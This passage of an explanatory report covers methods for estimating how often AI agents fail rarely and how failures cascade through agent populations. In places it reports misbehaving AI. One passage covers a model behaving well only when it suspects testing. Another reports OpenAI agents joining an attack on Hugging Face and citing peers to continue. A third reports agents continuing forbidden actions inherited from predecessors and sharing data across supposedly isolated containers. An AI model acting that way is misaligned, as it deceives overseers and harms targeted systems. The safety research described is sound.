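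Counting still becomes too expensive if the act is rare enough. If its probability is one in a billion per call, estimating that probability with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 billion calls, or $100 million. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods. Some vary the input and have the model always pick its most likely token, while others keep the input fixed and study the random variation in the model's answers. A full estimate requires both, because agents receive many different inputs and may respond differently to the same one.

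### Estimating without finding a failure

Developers often search for inputs that make a model misbehave, then train the model to handle them. If such inputs are so rare that nobody finds one, the search gives little idea of how many remain. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published in 2024 by the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposes calculating the probability of misbehavior from the model's internal workings instead.

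The calculation follows the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. An analyst describes the possible inputs as a probability distribution, approximates how the first layer transforms it, replaces the result with a simpler distribution such as a bell curve, and repeats this for every layer. At the end, a detector outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for anything else, and the estimate is the probability of a 1.

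The estimate can depend heavily on whether features are assumed to be independent. Suppose that the detector responds only when 20 internal features are all unusually strong, and that each is unusually strong on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a response is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. If they always occur together, it is one in 100.

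The Center hoped that such estimates could also reveal a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, because even a model that deceives carefully should occasionally make a mistake. But it acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made that comparison on three tiny models with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of code, and estimated how often it would choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 samples.

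Importance sampling favoured inputs that made the model more likely to produce the chosen token. The main alternative split each sampled set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both methods beat simple counting, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two.

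Wu and Hilton still wanted a method that doesn't need to find a bad input. Suppose a trading agent sells everything when it reads one particular ten-digit number, and nearly correct numbers have no effect. A search would have to try billions of numbers, and until it found the right one, importance sampling would give an estimate of zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found this problem in practice. On models of the same three sizes, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. The recombined activations tended to give overestimates, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the activations, scoring each set by how close it came to producing the token. They made small random changes to the copies while keeping them close to typical activations.

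Their method was more accurate than recombination on two of the models and about equal on the third when overestimates and underestimates were about equally harmful. Recombination could do better when underestimates were much more harmful. An operator deciding whether to release thousands of trading agents might reasonably prefer an estimate that tends to be too high.

### Forecasting from a few hundred queries

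Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. They measured each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on another, so p can be above zero even if no test answer was harmful.

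The forecast relies on extreme-value theory. The analyst converts each query's p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores. The analyst then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extends the line to rarer queries. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

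For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a p of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 a p of about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, because some misses were very large.

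To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful answer or keyword, which may differ from the probability of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

### Making a model's failures common

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a given query. It first showed that testing each request only once can miss many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when it always picked its most likely token. With 10,000 random attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

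To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made unsafe versions of five open models. They took the difference between a model's average activations on unsafe and safe examples and added it to the model's activations while it wrote. They used importance sampling to correct for the change. They could also let the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and have the original model finish the answer. The later tokens have the same probability under both procedures, so they don't make the importance weights more variable.

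With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting. It also estimated much smaller probabilities, but the researchers' counts used only 10,000 samples per query, too few to check those estimates.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimates. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but the estimate was 19% for the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings. A low estimate for one query may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. The method also requires access to the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and a second model to judge harm. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges, whereas an agent acts over many steps.

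Transition path sampling, a method from statistical physics, can work without the model's parameters. An analyst cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours extreme texts. The analyst repeats this many times while gradually strengthening the preference for extreme texts, then combines all the samples and corrects for that preference.

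In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used this method to study how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could reach with the same number of tokens. Doubling the length of the simulation changed some of the rarest estimates considerably, so they trusted only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

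Readability works well as a guide because it can rise gradually. Whether an agent has deleted a database is a yes-or-no matter, and nearly every sample gives the same answer. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, therefore use a separate signal to guide the search. For unauthorised deletion, it might be the probability that the model gives to the delete command at each step. Their method has five steps:

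1. Make a copy of the model and have it write a batch of outputs.
2. Adjust the copy's parameters to increase the signal, with a penalty for moving its token probabilities away from the original model's.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights become too uneven, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.
4. Repeat with new outputs. The main tests used 300 rounds.
5. Stop training, draw a fresh set of outputs from the copy, and use importance sampling to estimate the original model's failure rate.

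Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most tests, the event was that a chosen token appeared somewhere in a short text. They could calculate accurate reference probabilities for these events, down to about one in a billion, by adding up the chance of the token's first appearance at each position.

For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value when the method used 128 samples after training. When the computation used for training is included, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting for events rarer than one in 10 million. But these events, in which a chosen word appears in a short text, are much simpler than an agent's mistake over hundreds of steps. The researchers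 used them because nobody has reliable reference probabilities for realistic failures this rare.

### Under-coverage

The altered model may fail often but mostly in different ways from the original. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage, meaning that the altered model gives too little probability to some of the ways the original can fail.

Suppose a model deletes the wrong database in 10 of every million runs, once because it misreads a file name and nine times because it confuses a test system with a live one. The altered model misreads the file name in half of its runs but confuses the two systems in only one run in 100,000.

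In about 99 out of 100 batches of 1,000 runs, the analyst sees only misread names and gets an estimate of about one in a million, which is ten times too low. In the remaining batch, a single confusion between systems has a huge weight and makes the estimate about 90 times too high. Checking for uneven weights wouldn't reveal the error in a typical batch, because the failures there all have the same weight. Splitting has the same problem when its score tracks only one route to disaster.

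*Amplify, Locate, Estimate* addresses this problem by measuring how quickly failures become rarer as the alteration is reduced. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with versions of a model from before and after safety training. They reverse the effect of the training on each token's probability and then push further in the same direction:

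log p(α) = log p(before) + α[log p(before) − log p(after)] − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the safer model, and 0 gives the earlier one. Higher values should make failures more common. The researchers first sample outputs at many values of α and measure how far the token probabilities have moved, without checking which outputs are failures. This helps them choose a value at which failures should be common but their rate is still rising steadily. They then check about 1,000 outputs at that value for failures.

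The share of failures gives the rate at that point. The analyst can also use the token probabilities of those failures to calculate how quickly each becomes more likely as α rises. The average of these values gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. The analyst can then extend a straight line with that slope back to the safer model to estimate its failure rate. In one test, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α = 4.5, or about 12%. With a hypothetical slope of 1.5, the estimated rate for the safer model, where α is 5.5 lower, would be 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000.

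Reichherzer and colleagues tested this on insecure code written by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. The table shows five of the 12 harder cases, in which the model had to write a whole function. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matched the direct count.

| Share of the original's failures that also appeared in the altered samples | Failure rate from direct counting | Ratio for extrapolation | Ratio for importance sampling |
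|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 in 100,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 10 in 100,000 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 390 in 100,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 19 in 100,000 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Importance sampling produced large overestimates and underestimates when coverage was low, but was more accurate than extrapolation when coverage was high. Analysts usually can't tell whether coverage is high or low, because measuring it requires a collection of the original model's failures. But they can calculate both estimates from the same outputs and treat a large disagreement as a warning.

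The results also depend on what counts as a failure. In the cases with rates of 10 and 8 in 100,000, every directly counted failure came from code that loaded data safely but failed the security test because it mishandled an error, so these failures don't show that the code was unsafe.

### From one run to billions

Suppose that a harmful act has a probability of one in a billion per run and that agents make 10 billion runs. If each use of a tool counts as a run, Robinhood's agents would reach that number in about 11 months at the rate the company reported in September 2026. The expected number of harmful acts is

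10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10

If each of 10¹⁰ independent runs has a 10⁻⁹ chance of producing a harmful act, the chance that none does is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If the true probability per run is ten times lower, the expected number of harmful acts falls from ten to one, and the chance of none rises to 37%. Tenfold errors are common with these methods, and an error of that size can make a harmful act look almost certain when there is a fair chance of avoiding one.

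Real runs don't all have the same probability of causing a harmful act, so the expected number of harmful acts is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose one run in a million, or 10,000 runs in total, contains an unlucky wording with a 20% chance of causing the act. Those runs would add about 2,000 harmful acts to the original ten. An analyst who tested only ordinary wordings would miss almost all of the risk.

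Not every harmful act starts a collective failure. To estimate how often one does, the analyst can insert the act into a simulated population, as with the false headline in the earlier example, and count how often a collapse follows. If that happens one time in 20, ten acts would produce an average of 0.5 collapses, and the chance of at least one would be about 40%, again assuming the acts are independent.

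### What other agents change

In a population, agents also write one another's inputs. One agent's unusual trade or message may put others in situations that no test query resembled. The OpenAI agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue an attack had read input that a test of one isolated model would not have included. Analysts can't assume that a probability measured on users' requests will hold for messages from other agents, given how much ordinary rewording changed the results for Phi-4.

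Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations by simulating the user's replies and multiplying the importance weights across turns. An analyst could simulate other agents in the same way, but each additional turn would make the weights more variable. With enough agents, the analyst would be simulating a population, which the single-model approach was supposed to avoid.

The calculation for 10 billion runs also leaves out triggers that can make many agents fail at once and failures that spread from one agent to the next. Some collective failures don't begin with a rare act. Waymo's cars requested help at dark traffic lights as programmed, and crypto exchanges closed positions under their normal rules. Even a perfect estimate of how often one of these systems malfunctions would not have predicted those events.

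Researchers disagree about whether the Alignment Research Center's approach could extend from one network to an organisation of models. Sceptics point out that a model reasoning in words must repeatedly pick a single token, an abrupt step that is hard to follow with smooth approximations. The calculation would also have to repeat every layer for each token.

Supporters reply that analysing even one pass through a network requires following the concepts it uses, and that analysing longer reasoning should require similar methods. In an organisation, some of the relevant information is inside the models, some is in their messages, and some is spread across several models. Supporters argue that information of the last kind can affect the organisation's output only if some model uses it. They expect the methods to be easier to extend to organisations for worst-case estimates than for estimates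 of typical use, and they admit that the whole approach may well fail.

The argument for starting from a single model is more convincing for agents that pass documents to one another than for agents in a market. In May 2010, a shortage of buyers helped turn a fund's large sale into a crash. The fund's selling program responded only to trading volume, so an analyst who understood it perfectly would still have needed a model of the surrounding market to estimate the risk of a crash.

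## Calculating a population's behaviour from one agent's responses

Supporters of starting from a single model think that analysts can also measure how that model reacts to other agents. An analyst can tell a trading agent that two of the five agents it follows have sold, ask what it does next, and repeat the query enough times to estimate how often it sells. The analyst then calculates what a population of such agents would do, without running the population itself.

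### Branching processes

The simplest calculation treats a failure like an infection. The reproduction number R is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes a behaviour. A seed, meaning an agent that fails without any influence from others, affects R agents on average, those affect R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the seed, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

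The average total is 2 agents at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99, but individual outcomes vary widely. If each affected agent independently passes the behaviour on to a Poisson-distributed number of others with mean R, then at R = 0.9 about 41% of seeds affect no other agents, and about 1.7% lead to a total of 100 or more affected agents.

If R is above 1, a seed may still fizzle out, but it can also start an outbreak that reaches a substantial share of the population. Let s be the chance of such a large outbreak. Each agent that the seed affects has the same chance s of starting one, so on average Rs of them do, and the chance that none does is e^(−Rs). Therefore

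s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

If seeds appear independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one large outbreak in a year is 1 − e^(−λs).

| R | Chance that one seed starts a large outbreak | Chance per year with one seed a year | Chance per year with ten seeds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 9% | 9% | 61% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 16% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 44% | 99.7% |

With ten seeds a year, an analyst who measures R as 1.0, give or take 0.1, therefore can't tell whether a large outbreak is likely or impossible. The table also suggests that lowering R can be more effective than preventing seeds. At R = 1.5, preventing nine out of ten seeds still leaves a 44% chance of a large outbreak each year, while bringing R below 1 would prevent large outbreaks altogether.

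R is not enough if a few agents do most of the spreading. In the simulated populations of language-model agents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents affected early on passed the behaviour to nobody, and the top fifth accounted for 62% of the spread. A common formula for uneven spreading is

s = 1 − (1 + Rs/d)^(−d)

where a smaller d means that fewer agents do the spreading. With R = 1.5 and d = 0.5, half of the affected agents pass the behaviour to nobody, and s falls from 58% to 23%. An analyst who knew only the average would overestimate the chance of an outbreak by a factor of two and a half.

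### An epidemic account of loss of control

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a report from a laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, proposes that such events work like epidemics. One agent finds a forbidden shortcut by accident, others adopt it when they read that agent's work, and some later correct themselves. The reproduction number, R, is then the number of agents that receive an affected agent's work before someone corrects or isolates that agent, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the shortcut.

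If the population contains several models, the analyst needs to estimate, for each pair of models, the average number of agents of one model to which an affected agent of the other passes the behaviour. The pairs include each model with itself, and R is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. Suppose that an affected agent built on model A passes the behaviour to an average of 0.5 other A agents and 2 B agents, while an affected B agent passes it to 0.4 A agents and 0.5 other B agents. The behaviour would die out in a population of only A agents or only B agents. In the mixed population, R is 0.5 + √(2 × 0.4), or about 1.39, so the behaviour can spread widely.

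Wu and colleagues measured one part of this process, the chance that a recipient carries out a harmful action. They wrote 20 scenarios, such as handling a refund or releasing software, and ran each scenario once under each of three conditions. The agent received a legitimate task, a direct request to do something forbidden, or half-finished work in which a predecessor was about to take the forbidden action. A different model, with weakened safeguards, had written the predecessor's part.

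| Model | Harm on legitimate tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

These agents were far more likely to continue a harmful plan than to start one, so a population could look safe in ordinary tests and still let a rare failure spread. The details of what an agent inherited also mattered. DeepSeek caused no harm in 60 runs where the researchers cut the predecessor's work short, but it often ran out of time, so these runs don't show that it recognised the danger.

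The experiment provides almost no information about how often seeds appear. Even if an agent causes no harm in 20 independent tasks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. The result is compatible with failure on about one task in seven or on one in a billion.

The number of recipients is also unknown. If 55% of recipients adopt a shortcut and pass it on, R is 0.55 when each affected agent reaches one other, so the shortcut dies out, but R is 1.1 when each reaches two, so it can keep spreading. Wu and colleagues found that, with one common testing tool's default settings, agents in supposedly separate containers could exchange data over a shared network, but this doesn't show how often agents find or use that route.

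To estimate R for a real population, an operator would need to log who reads whose output, how often readers adopt a harmful plan and pass it on, and how long correction takes. To estimate the probability of an outbreak, the operator would also need to know how often seeds arise naturally. Wu and colleagues have none of these figures, which they say must all come from the same deployment. Their experiments also stop after a single handover, so they don't show a failure spreading from agent to agent.

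### Mean-field theory

A branching process treats each contact as a separate chance to pass on a behaviour. But an agent may ignore one neighbour that sells, yet sell when three do. Mean-field theory can handle this by replacing each agent's particular neighbours with average ones. The analyst assumes that some share of neighbours has sold, calculates what share of agents would sell in response, and looks for a value at which the two shares are equal.

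For example, suppose that each agent in a large random network watches four others and sells once at least two of them have sold. A share ρ of agents sells at the start for other reasons. Let q be the chance that a given neighbour has sold. That neighbour either sold at the start or has seen at least two of its three other contacts sell, so

q = ρ + (1 − ρ)(3q² − 2q³)

The analyst starts from q = 0 and applies the formula repeatedly until q stops changing, then converts q into the share of all agents that sell.

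| Share selling at the start | Share selling in the end |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 11% | 30% |
| 12% | 100% |

The tipping point is one ninth, or about 11.1%. The earlier estimate that about 400 of 1,000 robotaxis would get stuck also came from finding a self-consistent number.

### When one seed is enough

In that example, a single seller can't start a cascade, because no agent responds to just one. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, worked out when a single seed can start one. In his model, an agent switches once a certain fraction of its contacts has switched. He calls an agent vulnerable if one contact is enough. Let p(k) be the share of agents with k contacts, v(k) the chance that such an agent is vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. A single seed can start a very large cascade if

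the sum over k of k(k − 1) × v(k) × p(k) / z is greater than 1

The sum is the reproduction number when very few agents start with the behaviour. Agents with more contacts are easier to reach, which accounts for the factor k, and each agent reached can pass the behaviour to its k − 1 other contacts.

Adding links gives a behaviour more routes to spread, but it also makes each agent less responsive to any one contact. If agents switch when 18% of their contacts have, one contact is enough for an agent with five contacts (20%) but not for an agent with six (17%). Large cascades are therefore possible only at intermediate levels of connection. Near the upper limit, with about six contacts per agent, Watts ran 1,000 trials and saw one giant cascade, while the rest stayed small. Someone who watched a few hundred of those trials would probably have concluded that the system was stable, and a curve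 fitted to the small cascades would not have predicted the giant one.

### A test on networks of 1,000 agents

Watts had to assume how people respond to their neighbours. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how a language model responds and checked the resulting predictions against full simulations. Their agents played social network users deciding whether to share a political post. Two of the four posts were about migration, one was about defunding the police and one was about gun rights. The prompt contained the post and the number of followed accounts that supported it, and the agent answered yes or no. All the agents used mistral:7b, a small open model.

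The researchers defined f(m,k) as the chance that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They estimated it from 200 queries for each combination of post, m and k, with k up to 155. This took about two million queries per post, which would cost about $2,000 at the price of $0.001 per query used in earlier examples. The standard error of each estimate was at most 3.5 percentage points.

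An agent that declines gets another chance each time one more contact shares the post. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is therefore

F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × … × (1 − f(m,k))

Suppose an agent that hasn't already shared has a 5% chance of sharing after one contact has shared, 10% after two and 20% after three. The chance that it has shared by the third is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 32%. Baumann and Starnini use F in a mean-field theory that allows agents to have different numbers of contacts.

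For the full simulations, the researchers placed 1,000 agents on three kinds of network and queried the model for every decision. Two were random networks in which agents had an average of two and five contacts, respectively. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts and a few hubs had many more. They ran 100 cascades for each combination of post, network and starting share, using up to 12 starting shares.

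The theory's predictions were close to the results of the full simulations. In the random network with five contacts, the predicted starting share needed to reach half of the agents ranged from 5.8% to 21.1%, depending on the post, and the simulated share ranged from 5.9% to 20.6%. In the network with hubs, the predicted range was 4.4% to 13.3% and the simulated range was 5.6% to 14.7%. The post about the police spread slightly more easily than the theory predicted.

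Baumann and Starnini point out that they expected this agreement, because the simulated agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, all of which the researchers had varied in their measurements. The experiment shows that the calculation works when the measurements cover everything the agents respond to, but not that anyone could measure all of that for a trading agent with a long history and access to the news.

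### Predictions that ignore the number of contacts

Most earlier work of this kind measured one response in groups where every agent was in the same position. The researchers also showed that such a measurement can miss large differences between agents that see the same fraction of their contacts share a post. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while one that saw 20 of 100 share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

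Averaging the response over every number of contacts found in a network gave poor predictions. In the network with hubs, the averaged response predicted that a starting share of 1% or less could cause a large cascade, instead of 4% to 13%. Each number of contacts counted equally in the average, so the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94% of the weight. Weighting each number of contacts by how many agents had it reduced the error in the predicted size of cascades but didn't remove it.

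Results were usually even worse when the analyst assumed that every agent responded like one with 155 contacts. A starting share of 0.5% set off a large cascade in every network if the analyst matched agents by the fraction of contacts that had shared, but almost nothing spread if the analyst matched them by the number that had shared. The same measurement could therefore lead the analyst to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

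The response to a single contact also mattered. An agent with one sharer among three contacts shared the gun-rights post 82% of the time and each of the other posts at most 23%. In the sparsest network, Watts's sum was 0.79 for the gun-rights post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the rest. Because 0.79 is below 1, a post shared by one agent at the start should die out. But when about 16 of the 1,000 agents shared the gun-rights post at the start, it reached about 730 agents. A branching process with a reproduction number of 0.79 would have reached only about 76. The post spread further because some agents that had declined after seeing one sharer agreed after seeing two or three. An operator who measures R from isolated failures and finds it well below 1 could still be close to a tipping point.

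Errors in the measured response distort the prediction most near the tipping point, which is also where an operator most needs to know whether a cascade will happen. If one extra active link leads to an average of g more, a small error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − g), which is 10 at g = 0.9 and 100 at g = 0.99.

### Memory, larger models and sudden switches

The experiment used one small model, one prompt and four posts, but others have tried similar methods under different conditions. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used four larger models, including GPT-4o, and gave agents a memory of their last five interactions. Pairs of agents earned points when both chose the same word from two options. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word under all 1,365 possible memories, then simulated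 populations without querying the models again. In large enough populations, mean-field theory predicted which word would become dominant, while in smaller ones chance also affected the outcome.

Memory therefore doesn't rule out the method. The possible histories of five exchanges involving two words are easy to list, but an agent with 50,000 tokens of context can be in far more states than anyone could test, so the analyst has to guess which parts of the context matter.

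El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, fitted a response rule to records of discussions instead of measuring it directly. They simulated about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, that exchanged messages about mathematics problems or political statements over eight rounds. Their rule accounted for which agents were connected, and it predicted individual opinions better than a version in which everyone responded to the group average. From the agents' first opinions, it also predicted how often groups would end in each of five kinds of outcome, such as a switch of majority, with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points. This error is acceptable for common outcomes, but it is too large for estimating an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 groups, because it is hundreds of times that outcome's frequency.

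El and colleagues also found that rerunning the same group with the same question and connections often produced a different outcome. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, found a more extreme version of this with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In each run, 20 agents chose among 16 positions. One reward drew them towards the experimenter's preferred position, and another drew them away from it. In all 72 runs, the agents gathered around one position or another, although a smooth theory predicted that the population would shift gradually as the rewards changed. When the two rewards were about equally attractive, the random seed determined which position the agents gathered around.

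Qian's result rules out the smooth formula for these agents but not mean-field theory in general, since the kind that Baumann and Starnini used also predicts sudden jumps. It also shows that an average over runs can be misleading. If half of the runs end at one position and half at another, the average lies in between, where no run ended.

Populations can also get stuck after a switch. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), stubborn agents pushed others into a position the others would not have taken alone. In one case, the group kept that position after the researchers removed the 35 stubborn agents. To predict how long a failure will last, an analyst would therefore need to know the population's history as well as how its agents respond now.

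### From a tipping point to a probability

The probability of a collapse depends on the tipping point and on whether the agents' initial decisions to sell are correlated. In the example in which each agent watches four others, a population of 1,000 tips when about 112 agents sell at the start. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of selling for its own reasons on any day, about 50 sell on a typical day, and the chance of 112 or more is less than one in 100 trillion. Now suppose that news raises every agent's chance to 15% on one day in 1,000. About 150 then sell at the start, and the population almost always tips. This raises the chance of a collapse to about one in 1,000 per day, although the agents respond to their neighbours exactly as before.

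Even without shared news, a population can jump between states through an unlucky run of individual choices. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly agents follow a majority. They found that when this tendency is too weak to produce agreement directly, the average wait for agreement by chance grows exponentially with group size. The probability of such a jump in a given period is then roughly e^(−cN), where N is the number of agents and c depends on how they respond.

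With N = 1,000 agents and c = 0.014, the probability of a rare jump is about one in 1.2 million. If the true value of c is 10% lower, the probability is about four times as high. With 10,000 agents, the same 10% error changes the probability by a factor of about 1.2 million. An error in the measured response can therefore make the estimated probability useless even when it barely moves the tipping point.

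## The view that no reliable probability can be given

In the last example, a 10% error in one measured response changed the estimated probability by a factor of about 1.2 million. Sceptics think such errors are unavoidable when the failure is rare and collective. They would stop estimating how likely a disaster is and instead limit how much damage a population of agents can do.

### Fat tails, reactions and tight coupling

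Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, object to single forecasts of fat-tailed quantities. They wrote about pandemics, but the argument applies to any loss whose extremes follow a power law, so that P(X > x) shrinks in proportion to x^(−α). (In the peaks-over-threshold formula, α is 1/k.) If α is 1 or less, the quantity has no finite average, and the average of the recorded losses does not converge, however long the record. Taleb and colleagues treat any quantity with an α of up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice. At an α of about 1.13, an average of 100 trillion observations is only about as reliable as one of 30 observations from a bell curve.

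The cyber-insurance claims described earlier are well inside this range. Events became about 5.5 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, which makes α about 0.74. Real losses can't exceed the size of the world economy, so they do have an average. But that average depends mostly on the upper limit, which the claims don't show.

Taleb and colleagues accept that the chance of passing a threshold is easier to estimate than the average loss, but they consider it nearly useless for managing risk because it doesn't show how far the loss will exceed the threshold. Under a power law with tail exponent α, losses above $1 billion average α/(α − 1) billion dollars, which is $3 billion if α is 1.5 and $11 billion if α is 1.1. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Taleb's critics, adds that the error in the loss can be infinite even when the error in the probability is small.

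This objection is weaker when the quantity has a natural limit, such as the share of agents that fail or the percentage fall in a price. Taleb and colleagues also accept the study of tails. They approve of the Dutch practice of using extreme-value theory to calculate extreme sea levels, including levels worse than any on record, and building dykes for them.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that forecasts change behaviour. Trading agents read the news, so a published estimate of the chance of a crash can change that chance, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Suppose that the chance of a crash this month is 1% if nobody publishes an estimate, and that agents' reactions add half a percentage point for each point in a published estimate. Publishing 1% then raises the chance to 1.5%, and the only estimate that is still right after publication is 2%. A warning can also prevent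 what it predicts. If a broker reads that the chance is 10% and caps its agents' trades, there may be no crash, and the warning will look wrong. Taleb and colleagues think nobody can fairly judge such a forecast by its accuracy.

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a similar view by studying accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that disasters are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't follow at the time, and tight coupling means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to step in. Small faults in such systems will occasionally combine into a disaster, and nobody can list the combinations beforehand. Perrow called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they result from how the system is built. He also warned that safety devices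 add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. The San Francisco stoppage is a good example, because Waymo had introduced the requests for confirmation as a precaution.

Perrow's theory explains why a list of failures will be incomplete, but not how much of the risk the list omits. Commercial flying, for example, is complex and can leave pilots very little time to react, yet fatal crashes have become extremely rare.

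### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Suppose that an analyst uses splitting and finds a one-in-a-billion chance that a simulated market collapses. That is the chance of a collapse if the simulator is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the real chance also depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

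P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues give an example in which an argument puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the calculated figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

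A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw seems far too optimistic for a simulated population of AI agents. The last column of this table assumes a 10% chance that the simulator is badly wrong and a 1% chance of disaster if it is.

| Calculated probability | With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if flawed | With a 10% chance of a flaw and a 1% chance of disaster if flawed |
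|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

In the last column, the overall probability can't fall below one in 1,000, however small the calculated probability is. An operator whose calculated probability is already one in a million would gain almost nothing from more simulation runs, and should spend the money on checking the simulator.

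Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated probability is close to zero, the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower. This is their reply to the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than calculated.

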